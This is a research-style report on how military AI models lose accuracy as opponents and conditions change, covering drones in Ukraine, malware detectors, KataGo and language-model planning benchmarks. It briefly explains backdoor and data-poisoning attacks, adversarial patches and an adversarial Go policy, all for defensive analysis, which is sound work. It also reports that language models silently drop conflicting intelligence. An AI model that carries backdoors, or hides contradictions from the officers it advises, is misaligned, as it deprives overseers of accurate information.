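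Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes the same kind of contest over radio links. In 2023, small attack drones worked mainly on two radio bands. By 2025 their makers and operators had spread them over a much wider range. Jamming units needed far more equipment to cover it, and coverage along the front still has gaps. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable and have no radio link to jam. Molloy says these innovation cycles take weeks. Such changes would also have affected software trained in 2023 to recognise drones by their radio signals, although jammers themselves are not learned models.

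### Tampering with training data

An opponent may also try to influence what a model learns. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that an opponent can do this without breaking into a network. Camouflage and deception in the field can affect the images an army collects and the labels its analysts attach to them. If analysts mistakenly label dummy launchers as real, the next model will learn to identify dummies as real launchers. The risk recurs each time a model is retrained on data from places the opponent controls.

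In a backdoor attack, which the chapter regards as particularly insidious, an attacker alters some of the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so a model may pass all its tests and still contain a backdoor. The chapter therefore recommends monitoring the model's performance in use and making such attacks hard to carry out, for example by protecting the data.

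Ukrainian practice suggests where an opponent might tamper with training data. Some companies there train models on open-source data, including material from social media, and the National Academies note that manipulation of open data sets can be difficult to detect. Volunteers and private companies helped to label the Ukrainian defence ministry's own collection. The ministry set common labelling standards, mainly for consistency. Outside developers are vetted, and they train their models on the data inside a protected environment. The National Academies are warning about what an opponent could do, however, and there is much less evidence of armies poisoning each other's training data than of armies using nets and inflatable tanks.

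### Losses that no opponent caused

Most published accuracy figures concern changes of weather, place or camera angle. According to Military Times' summary of Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, the Maven software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, the software was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures describe the software of 2024 or earlier and don't show how accurate it is today.

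The Pentagon's data and Matviyuk's estimate measure different things, although Military Times presents the data as confirmation of the estimate. Bad weather makes images differ from the training data, but no adversary is causing the difference. The figure of less than 30% shows that accuracy can halve when images become unclear, not how much accuracy Maven would lose against a Russian crew with camouflage netting and a week to prepare.

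More recent publications do not settle how accurate Maven is now. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of yellow dust. Manson's book appeared in 2026, but US forces left Afghanistan in 2021, so at least the Afghan figure is probably several years old. The new background alone cut the success rate by more than half, although the people in the Philippines were not hiding from the software.

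Manson also told Bateman that automatic target recognition on board American drones had not succeeded. Developers had adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese ships, and in the summer of 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the software could sometimes identify a Chinese destroyer. She attributes the poor results partly to late deliveries, rivalry between offices and difficulty fitting the software to many types of drone, so they can't be read as a measure of its accuracy.

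A model's users may get no warning of such a drop. The clearest military example is a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, *Radar Sweep*, carried the story in December 2021.

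The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson recalled that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while it reported 90% confidence, and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

Later retellings have broadened the story. Military Times writes that the program scored about 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test that involved no enemy. Defense One calls the change a subtle tweak, although the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed, and nobody can tell from Simpson's account which of these lowered the accuracy. His figures are one official's spoken recollection, with no sample size. They still usefully illustrate how confidence can stay high while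 accuracy falls sharply.

More varied training images would help, but they are hard to obtain. As Defense One points out, a car company can photograph pedestrians from every angle, whereas an air force has few chances to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly use artificially generated images to make up for the shortage.

### Laboratory attacks in the field

Researchers have also designed attacks specifically for neural networks. These use small, calculated changes to an image, or a colourful printed pattern known as an adversarial patch, to make a network misclassify objects. In one famous case, the pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made a vision model classify it as a rifle. If these attacks worked as well in war as in the laboratory, an opponent could hide a vehicle from software with a sheet of printed paper. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this was realistic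 and concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

Their computer experiments seemed to support the academic view. They trained a simple network that classified 73% of small everyday images correctly. When the attacker knew everything about the network, its accuracy fell to 8%. When the attacker had neither the training data nor the network's design and had to build a substitute, accuracy still fell to 18%. Secrecy therefore helped only a little in this test, but the network was small and the attacker could alter every pixel, which is rarely possible outside a computer.

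For the field test, the team drove a Jeep through desert and woodland while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and placed others along its route. To favour the attacker, they assumed it had full knowledge of the three detection models they were testing. Patches added digitally to the images had reduced detection almost to zero, but the printed ones interfered only when the drone was low. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

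Military surveillance aircraft fly much higher, and the hiding side cannot choose the angle or distance from which they film. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field, which rules it out for anything that moves. A moving vehicle also appears in many frames. Even if a patch worked in 99% of them, software analysing 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but consecutive frames look much alike, so the real gaps could be longer.

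The study reached a similar conclusion about synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images from radar echoes and works at night. In simulated images, placing reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's score for locating and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its score to 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, so they may draw attention to the place someone wants to hide. The team didn't test reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle completely.

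Speech software was more vulnerable. A program that identified speakers of Mandarin was right 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% after a sophisticated attack. Crude interference with the sound reduced accuracy further, to 56% or 32% depending on the method. The sophisticated attack failed when the team played it through a microphone and sent it by radio. But Zhang and colleagues warned that newer attacks on speech systems required less knowledge of the target and were beginning to work over the air.

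The study recommends combining several kinds of sensor, because a printed pattern that works against a camera has no effect on radar. But several sensors can fail at once, and the study cites an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 despite carrying a camera, radar and a laser scanner. The software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded the record of her movement each time. A simple majority vote among the sensors would not have helped, because two of the three systems failed to identify her correctly.

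The study leaves out decoys and attacks through computer networks, and its results come from a small number of models and conditions. It also does not find that hiding from software is difficult in general. Zhang and colleagues doubt the specialised attacks partly because an opponent often has methods that are less expensive, more practical and more effective. Their findings are therefore compatible with Matviyuk's complaint about camouflage, since a net that hides a tank from a person can also hide it from a model, even if the crew doesn't know which model is in use.

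## Measured losses in experiments and benchmarks

Controlled experiments can measure how one model scores before and after a known change, which battlefield reports rarely include. The experiments use software and games instead of tanks, so their results don't apply directly to war. The best-measured contest is malware detection. People who write malware, which is software made to do harm, keep changing it to get past detectors. Researchers can test those detectors on public archives of millions of apps with known dates.

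### Why the dates of the test data matter

Researchers often test a malware detector by cross-validation. They split a collection of apps at random into, say, ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. A random split puts apps from every year in both the training and test sets. Malware also comes in families of near-copies, so a test sample probably has relatives in the training set, some newer than itself. A detector in real use can't learn from malware that hasn't been written yet, so mixing the dates overstates its accuracy.

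Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of alerts that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

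A perfect detector scores 1. The hypothetical launcher detector would score 0.77 before the opponent adapts and 0.28 once the opponent both hides launchers and uses lookalikes.

The malware detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the apps' dates were randomly mixed. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. DREBIN did better on malware older than its training data, scoring 0.76, probably because the newer data contained descendants of the older families. An army that tests its latest model on archived footage would similarly overestimate how well the model handles new footage.

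A subtler error arises when the harmless and malicious apps come from different years. The detector can then score well by recognising the year, for instance from new Android functions that only the harmless apps use. Similarly, a military detector trained on launchers photographed in winter and lorries photographed in summer might learn to recognise snow instead of launchers.

The proportion of malware in the test also affects the score. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when the test apps were newer than the training apps, but a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the same test. Pendlebury and colleagues cite estimates that only about 6% to 19% of Android apps are malicious, and launchers probably make up an even smaller share of the vehicles a drone films.

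To compare detectors over time, they introduced the area under time, or AUT, which is roughly the average score across the test months:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. A detector that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.6. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and a deep-learning detector had 0.64, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. In a test with mixed dates, the two had looked about equally good. Testing in date order can therefore change which model a buyer should choose, and the choice also depends on how soon the buyer can replace the model.

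### Twelve years of Android malware

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, ran this kind of test on about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, but kept back the last month of each year for a first test. They then tested the unchanged detectors on later years. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, did best in the first test. If 100 out of every 1,000 apps are malicious, its average error rates work out as follows:

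| Date of the apps | Malware found | Malware missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 98 | 2 | 24 | 80% |
| 2016–2017 | 49 | 51 | 17 | 75% |
| 2018–2025 | 36 | 64 | 12 | 75% |

The detector goes from missing almost no malware to missing nearly two-thirds of it, while the share of its alerts that are correct hardly changes. An analyst who checked only its alerts would have little reason to suspect a problem.

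The F1 scores behind these averages varied widely. They fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, were higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and fell again in 2024. On an older collection of apps, LightGBM's score dropped only from 86 to 67 out of 100 and then held at 68. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) also reports striking discrepancies between two Android data sets that cover the same period. None of these studies supports a general rate of decay that can be applied to other detectors.

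The loss can be much smaller over a shorter gap. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a standard detector called EMBER scored 0.948 on malware samples from the summer of 2023 and 0.905 on samples from the second half of 2024.

Some newer methods may also lose accuracy more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that runs each app and examines its behavior. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. But the test apps were about five years old or more when the paper appeared, so the models behind the agents may have learned about that malware during training, and it is still unclear how well the system would detect new malware.

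Malware writers caused only some of the losses. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) described 858,859 apps by their code and permissions, by their behaviour when run, and by which of their functions call which others. They found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones, especially in the structure of their function calls. Changes in Android and in programming practice probably explain this.

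This is hard to reconcile with Haque and colleagues' explanation that their false-alarm rate is low because harmless apps behave more consistently over time. A detector trained on old malware may instead raise no alert for anything unfamiliar, harmless or not. That would produce few false alarms and many misses, even if the harmless apps had changed a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues recommended combining several kinds of sensor, and the three descriptions of each app allow a rough test of that idea. With code and permissions alone, a LightGBM detector trained on apps from 2013 scored 92 on apps from 2014, 40 on those from 2016–2017 and 36 on those from 2018–2025. The best combination of descriptions raised the 2018–2025 score to 48 but did not improve the 2016–2017 score. When Kamol and colleagues trained a separate detector on each description, the three detectors agreed less and less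 over the years, and by 2024 they agreed less often than chance would predict. Extra sensors can therefore help, but the models that interpret their data can all become outdated at the same time.

In a study for the US Air Force, Steier and colleagues found distribution shift in the data sets for two cybersecurity tasks, detecting network intruders and identifying malware. They concluded that the recency of training data matters as well as its quality, so a clean but old data set may be poor training material. They recommended splitting each data set into segments and testing across them to estimate a "data decay rate", which an organisation can use to estimate the system's shelf life, meaning the time until it needs complete retraining. As a further check, they suggested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in two data sets.

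A shelf life is useful for planning, but the swings in the Android results suggest it can only be a rough guide. A decay rate estimated in quiet years would not predict a year like 2017. An opponent can also cause a sudden drop in performance on purpose, perhaps just after learning that a new model has entered service.

Malware tests are harder on a model than war in some ways and easier in others. Some of the detectors were more than ten years out of date by the end, which few owners would allow. But researchers can label an app by counting the antivirus programs that flag it, whereas an army may need someone to inspect the wreckage to label a target. The malware writers also weren't responding to these detectors, which the researchers trained later on old data. The losses therefore reflect general changes in malware, and an opponent who studies a specific model could do more damage.

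### An opponent trained to beat one Go program

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The program KataGo plays it better than any human and learned largely by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

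The adversary doesn't play Go well, but it wins by steering the game into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders. In the best-known version of the attack, it lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo responds too late. Ordinary strong opponents have little reason to play this way, so KataGo's training probably included few such positions. Because the rules of Go stay the same, this is a covariate shift in which the adversary chooses positions where KataGo is weakest.

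The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training against them. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without help from a computer. An opponent without access to an army's model might likewise find a weakness in a similar one and teach soldiers to exploit it.

The usual defence against such an attack is adversarial training, which adds examples of the attack to the training data. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's core weakness persisted even in versions trained this way. Go ought to be a favourable case for the defender because KataGo, unlike an army, has fixed rules, a full view of the board, and as many practice games as its owner can afford to run.

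In other respects the experiment favours the attacker more than war does. The adversary could practise against KataGo over many games and always knew who had won, whereas a launcher crew has far less chance to learn from its failures. The 97% figure shows what an opponent can achieve when practice is easy, but it is a poor guide to how often a tank crew could fool a drone.

### Language models with missing or contradictory intelligence

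A language model that advises commanders usually works from written reports, which can be incomplete or wrong. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model proposed a course of action and could earn up to ten points: three for choosing targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. The researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1.

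Three of the models were commercial services (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and three were large open models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick). The other three, Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, were small enough to run on a laptop, which represented frontline equipment.

Li and colleagues then repeated every scenario with damaged information. In some runs they deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, and in others they replaced the same shares of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.82 with 20% missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. It scored 0.48 with 40% of the information contradictory, so false reports lowered its score much more than the same amount of missing text did. Llama-3.2-3B scored only 0.17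 with complete information and 0.06 with 40% contradictory.

The models' answers suggest why. When a scenario had lost its details about terrain and nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, the models often decided by comparing those numbers alone. They did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. When two reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. An officer who reads only the resulting plan might never learn that the reports disagreed.

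Part of the drop comes from missing or false information rather than poor reasoning. An officer who lost 60% of a report would also plan worse, and the experiment compared the models only with each other. If a false report has replaced a true one, it may be impossible to work out the right answer from the text. The scores therefore measure how much the models depend on complete information, but not how much better a careful adviser would have done.

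The scoring also calls for some caution. Three of the tested models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also acted as judges, using checklists designed by military law experts. In a check on 27 scenarios, model judges using such checklists matched the experts 89% of the time on average, but that check covered the legality of plans, not their tactical quality. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.4 Pro until March, so the dates or the exact model version may be wrong.

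Even with complete information, scores varied considerably by model and terrain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 and 0.64. Letting five models reason at length before answering raised their tactical scores by only 0.02 on average.

The published results don't cover models released since these tests, so 0.48 may not be the limit of what a current model can do with contradictory intelligence. The experiment may also understate the effect of a real deception, because Li and colleagues chose at random which facts to damage, while an opponent who plants a false report will choose the fact that matters most.

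### A small model that strays from its teacher's games

A model's own mistakes can also put it in unfamiliar situations. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, studied a small, fast model, the decider, that learned to play scenes from the shooting game Doom by imitating a teacher, a method called distillation. The teacher was a hand-written program that read every enemy's exact position. The decider received a short text description instead and learned from 300 of the teacher's games.

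In situations from the teacher's own games, the decider chose the same action as the teacher 98.4% of the time. In 60 games that it played itself, agreement fell to 88.8%, so its error rate rose about sevenfold, from 1.6% to 11.2%. One wrong action can put the decider in a position the teacher never reached, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

The researchers counted how many of these situations were new, looking only at moments when an enemy was in view and the gun was loaded. In two rounds of the decider's own games, 49% and 48% of the descriptions did not appear in its training data, compared with 8% in teacher games set aside for checking. A description counted as new if it differed in any detail, and some of the new ones were probably easy.

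Shin and colleagues also separated the effect of bad decisions from that of late ones. They ran a second version of the teacher that waited about as long as the decider takes before each action. The normal teacher hit with 95.5% of its shots, the delayed teacher with 86.8% and the decider with 80.0%. Delay therefore accounted for 8.7 percentage points of the loss and worse decisions for 6.8. On another computer, which hardly ever skipped a step of the game, the loss from delay disappeared, but worse decisions still reduced accuracy by 5.6 points.

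Retraining on situations the decider actually met recovered part of this loss. The researchers collected nearly 93,000 decisions from the decider's own games, labelled each with the action the teacher would have taken, and added them to the training data. Shooting accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.1 points in different tests. Another model, trained with the same number of extra examples from the teacher's games, hit with 77.2% of its shots, compared with 84.8% for the model that had learned from the decider's games.

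The enemies in the game don't adapt to the decider, and the study covers only a few simple scenes and one type of small model. In a second scene, where the teacher was a poor player, the decider outscored it. But the gap between 98.4% and 88.8% is a useful warning for anyone who wants to put a small model on a drone. Developers who test the model only on recordings of skilled pilots will measure the equivalent of the higher figure, and won't see the lower one until the model flies the drone itself.

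### Losses with and without an opponent

When a model's accuracy falls, its owner needs to know whether an opponent is responsible, because the remedies differ. *REPLICANT* (2026) measures both kinds of loss on the same malware detectors. It reports the F1 score on ordinary new samples, averaged over time, and the share of attacks that succeed when a program trained to disguise malware is given full information about the detector.

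| Treatment of the detector | Average F1 on later samples | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Regular updates with new labelled samples | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Training on disguised malware | 29.5 | Almost none |
| RAL, a method that combines the two | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Regular updates recover much of the accuracy a detector loses as malware changes in ordinary ways, but they hardly hinder a deliberate attacker. Training on disguised malware stops the attacker but does little about ordinary change. Simply adding regular updates to a detector already trained on disguised malware weakened its protection, and about a fifth of attacks succeeded. RAL did well on both measures, but the attacking programs used fixed methods while the other malware changed. The Go results give some reason to doubt that RAL's protection would last against an attacker who started learning again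 from scratch.

A falling score alone doesn't show an owner which of these losses has occurred. KataGo lost because an opponent had looked for its weaknesses. The decider ended up in unfamiliar situations without anyone trying to mislead it, and Maven's poor results in bad weather also came from unfamiliar conditions rather than an adversary. Deleted sentences in a military scenario represent missing information, which a broken radio can cause as easily as an enemy can. The Android benchmarks mix several causes, so their losses don't reliably measure how much damage malware writers did.

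In the field, an army could get a rough idea of why its detector is missing enemy launchers by parking some of its own, undisguised, in the area under surveillance. If the detector misses those too, the likely cause is the weather, the terrain or the camera. If it finds them but still misses the enemy's, the enemy has probably changed something.

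## Detecting change and retraining in time

An army whose model has gone stale must notice that the data have changed, collect new examples, label them, retrain the model, test it and install the update wherever the model runs. The opponent's new tactic keeps working until the update is installed, so fast computers help little if nobody notices the change for a month.

### Noticing the change

The National Academies call detecting distribution shift a major challenge, partly because many shifts are gradual. For example, dirt builds up on a lens or a landscape slowly changes, and no single day looks unusual. An army can also cause a shift itself by updating a sensor's software.

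A drift alarm is an automatic warning that the data have changed. One common type compares recent inputs with the training inputs, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Steier and colleagues suggested. It needs no labels, so it can run every day, but it is slow to detect changes in rare targets. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 vehicles are launchers, and half of those get a disguise that changes their measured length. Only 5% of the vehicles have changed, so the gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of length can't exceed 0.05. Even with a very large training set, the test needs about 740 recent vehicles to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. If only 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it needs about 74,000.

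Snow changes every image, so an alarm based on changes in the images goes off at once, even if the detector still works. The alarm also misses concept drift if the scenes look the same as before. For example, a closed shed looks the same whether it holds a launcher or a tractor.

Another type of alarm monitors the model's confidence scores and warns when they fall. It is useful for images too dark or blurred to fit any class well, but it misses a good disguise, which need not lower the scores. As the National Academies put it, models "do not know what they do not know." The Air Force program that Simpson described would not have set off such an alarm, because its confidence stayed high.

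Checking the model's output against confirmed outcomes is the most reliable of the three methods, because it is the only one that directly measures whether the model was right. But confirmation comes late, because somebody has to photograph the wreck, question a prisoner or wait for the clouds to clear. Armies also mostly confirm what the model has already found, because they strike and then inspect the places it flagged. In the Android tests by Haque and colleagues, checking only the alerts would have given little sign that the detector was missing more and more malware.

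An army can reduce this problem by checking some vehicles that raised no alert. In the earlier example, 10 of 865 such vehicles were launchers before the opponent began hiding them, and 55 of 910 were afterwards. If analysts pick 100 of them at random and identify each one, they can expect to find about one launcher before the change and six after it. An alarm that goes off at four or more launchers would give a false warning about 3% of the time and catch the change about 86% of the time. However, identifying 100 vehicles behind enemy lines is difficult. The method also finds only launchers that the camera recorded as some other vehicle, so it would miss one in a closed shed.

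The National Academies recommend testing the monitoring software as well as the model. Testers should make the model fail in a simulated attack and check whether the software detects the failure.

### From new examples to a working update

Once an army detects a change, it needs examples of the new tactic to retrain its model, and the opponent will try to provide as few as possible. In the Finnish doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning*, Vasankari (2026) argues that data limit military AI more than algorithms do. One of the dissertation's studies found that a model for sonar images failed because the sensor data were poor. Retraining on more images of the same quality would probably not have helped much.

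Training a model can require many examples. A Ukrainian specialist told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that a company building an interceptor for Shahed attack drones needs thousands of images of them from different angles. When a new variant appears, only a handful of images may be available.

Labelling requires somebody to find out what each image shows. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes how specialists take apart wreckage to learn what has changed. They had recently found a magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, in a Russian Geran drone. A week or two later, they were still investigating what it was for and whether Russia might use it widely. A model that relies on camera images would also have trouble because photographs don't show a part inside the drone.

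Retraining itself can be quick once the images are available, as the overnight retraining of Maven's algorithms in 2022 showed.

Testing takes longer because it requires confirmed examples that the developers haven't used for training. If a new model finds 27 of 30 launchers in a test, its measured hit rate is 90%, but its true hit rate could plausibly be from 74% to 97%. With 270 out of 300, the range narrows to 86–93%. When a tactic is new, an army may not have 300 confirmed examples, and setting some aside for testing leaves fewer for training.

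The update then has to reach the equipment. An office computer can download it in minutes, but radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone may have to surface or return to its ship to receive it. Security approval can also take time. Until every unit has installed the update, two analysts may see different alerts for the same vehicle.

### What delay does to average accuracy

A simple model shows how much these delays matter. The opponent changes its tactics every P weeks, and an update takes D weeks, counted from the opponent's change until the new version is in use. Accuracy is a while the model is current and b while it is stale. In each period of P weeks, the model is stale for D weeks and current for the other P − D, so average accuracy is [bD + a(P − D)]/P. If D is as long as P or longer, the opponent changes again before the update arrives and the model is always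 stale. Both cases fit into one formula:

average accuracy = a − (a − b) × min(D/P, 1)

Here min(D/P, 1) means the smaller of D/P and 1. For the launcher detector, a = 90% and b = 45%, its hit rates before and after the opponent hides half the launchers the detector used to find. If P is 8 weeks and an update takes two weeks, average accuracy is about 79%. If an update takes eight weeks, average accuracy is 45%, the same as with no updates.

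The formula can also help an army decide what to improve. If updates take six weeks, the average is 56%. Raising the accuracy of the current model from 90% to 95% adds about one percentage point, while cutting the delay to four weeks adds 11 points and brings the average to 67.5%. With the six-week delay, the army would reach the same average if its stale model still found 60% of the launchers instead of 45%, perhaps because it relied on features that are hard to disguise. This agrees with an account published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2026), in which a participant in Ukrainian combat teams observed that the speed of the adversary's response proved more decisive than the quality of the system.

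The formula assumes that every enemy unit changes tactics on the same day, that the army notices each change, and that each update restores accuracy completely. In reality, some crews will keep parking in fields for months, so even a model updated late will find some launchers. The opponent may also save a new disguise for the first day of an offensive, in which case the average matters less than b. The formula also treats accuracy as a single number, although an update can improve the hit rate and raise the false-alarm rate at the same time.

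It also assumes that the opponent changes on a fixed schedule. Predictions are performative if the opponent instead reacts to each new version of the model. The model then stays current for the R weeks the opponent needs to respond and is stale for the next D weeks, so the average becomes (aR + bD)/(R + D). With R and D both eight weeks, the average is 67.5% instead of 45%. A slow army does better under this assumption because the opponent has no reason to change again while its current tactic is working.

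### How fast tactics change at the front

Estimates of the adaptation cycle in the war in Ukraine mostly range from a few weeks to a few months. CityNews' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) cites a French parliamentary analysis in which opposing forces take an average of six weeks to develop a countermeasure to new technology. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the research organisation CNA, says the cycle for new drones and defences against them takes two weeks to three months, according to the Romanian news report *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO* (Gândul). The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that the cycle typically takes a few months and sometimes a few weeks.

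The fastest figures come from former CIA director David Petraeus, who says in Dagens' *Ukraine's drone surge hits Russian forces and oil industry hard* that Ukrainian systems get software updates in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks. He offers no data, and a software update doesn't necessarily include a retrained model.

Specialists who examine Russian wreckage are less optimistic. They told The Kyiv Independent that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. D would then be longer than P, and Ukraine's defences would always be out of date. Yet Muchitsch (2026) reports in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* that Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones rose from 50–60% to nearly 80% within a few months. Countermeasures evidently keep some value after the drone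 changes. However, the interception rate covers all of Ukraine's air defence, so it doesn't measure how well any one recognition model performed.

Most of these estimates come from people's judgement, and they mix very different kinds of change. Janis Kazocins, a former security adviser to Latvia's president, told CityNews about a Ukrainian system that detected Russian drones by their sound so that machine guns could shoot them down. The Russians began flying the drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' reach, but the software might still have recognised their sound. By contrast, CEPA notes that Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage structures to their vehicles, so a model trained on older images may not recognise a tank.

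An army's response to one change can make its own models stale. In November 2025, Russian vehicles used thick fog to break through near Pokrovsk, because most Ukrainian drones still had ordinary cameras. Ukraine soon fitted many drones with thermal cameras, which can see through fog, and Gândul credits them with ending the Russian advantage. A tank with a hot engine looks very different in a thermal image than in a daylight picture, so a recognition model trained only on daylight pictures would need new training data.

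The table applies the formula to three cycle lengths within Bendett's range, again with a = 90% and b = 45%.

| Opponent changes every | Update takes 6 days | Update takes 4 weeks | Update takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 71% | 45% | 45% |
| 6 weeks | 84% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 months | 87% | 76% | 45% |

An update that takes six months is too late in every row of the table. An update that takes four weeks is useful against an opponent who changes every three months, but not against one who changes every two weeks.

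It is unclear whether Russia or Ukraine adapts faster. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, based on visits between 2022 and 2025, reports that tactical leaders saw Russia marginally ahead in tactical adaptation. Dagens cites a later assessment by the Institute for the Study of War that Russia has concentrated on mass-producing existing drones while Ukraine innovates. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Russian firms that sell to both civilian and military customers continuously retrain their models on data from both kinds of work.

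### Six months to six days in undersea mine detection

The clearest published retraining times come from Project AMMO, which updates the models that US Navy underwater drones use to recognise mines. The Navy began the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Five companies supplied tools that let Navy developers track, modify and redeploy the models (ExecutiveBiz). The Unit claims that the time for an update fell from six months to a few days (Verdict, 2024). Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* puts the reduction at 97%, which would leave five or six days, and says the Navy demonstrated the reduction at an exercise in autumn 2023.

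Domino, one of the five companies, claims a greater improvement, with retraining cut from 12 months to six days and installation on the underwater drones from six months to six days. The two accounts may measure from different starting points. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reports a new contract worth up to $99.7 million, under which Domino's software can teach the drones to identify new types of mine within days. A Domino executive said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". A Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment.

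These figures come from the organisations that ran the project or sell the software, and they measure speed but don't show how many mines the updated models found. Six days may be the whole delay if the Navy already has labelled sonar images of an Iranian mine. If it first needs five weeks to notice a new type, find examples and label them, D is nearly six weeks, and with P = 8 the formula gives an average of 57%, compared with 85% for six days.

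Mines are also an easier case than launchers in some respects, because a mine already on the seabed doesn't move into hiding when a new model enters service. Much of the difficulty comes from the surroundings. The Unit's Alex Campbell, quoted by Latent AI, another of the five companies, says the seabed looks different in the Red Sea than off Hawaii. The US Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for research proposals, likewise says that marine life and clutter degrade recognition in coastal waters. The Navy can survey a seabed before it has to search it for mines. But Campbell says the models must also adapt to changing enemy tactics, and the Navy can't photograph a disguise the enemy hasn't used yet.

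### Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine has tried to shorten the search for training data by giving many developers access to the same collection. The Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform for training and testing military models, launched on 20 January 2026 (Hubina, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*, 2026) and runs on Palantir's software. Ukrainian defence companies can apply for access and must pass a security check (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). More than 100 had access by 11 June (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, 2026).

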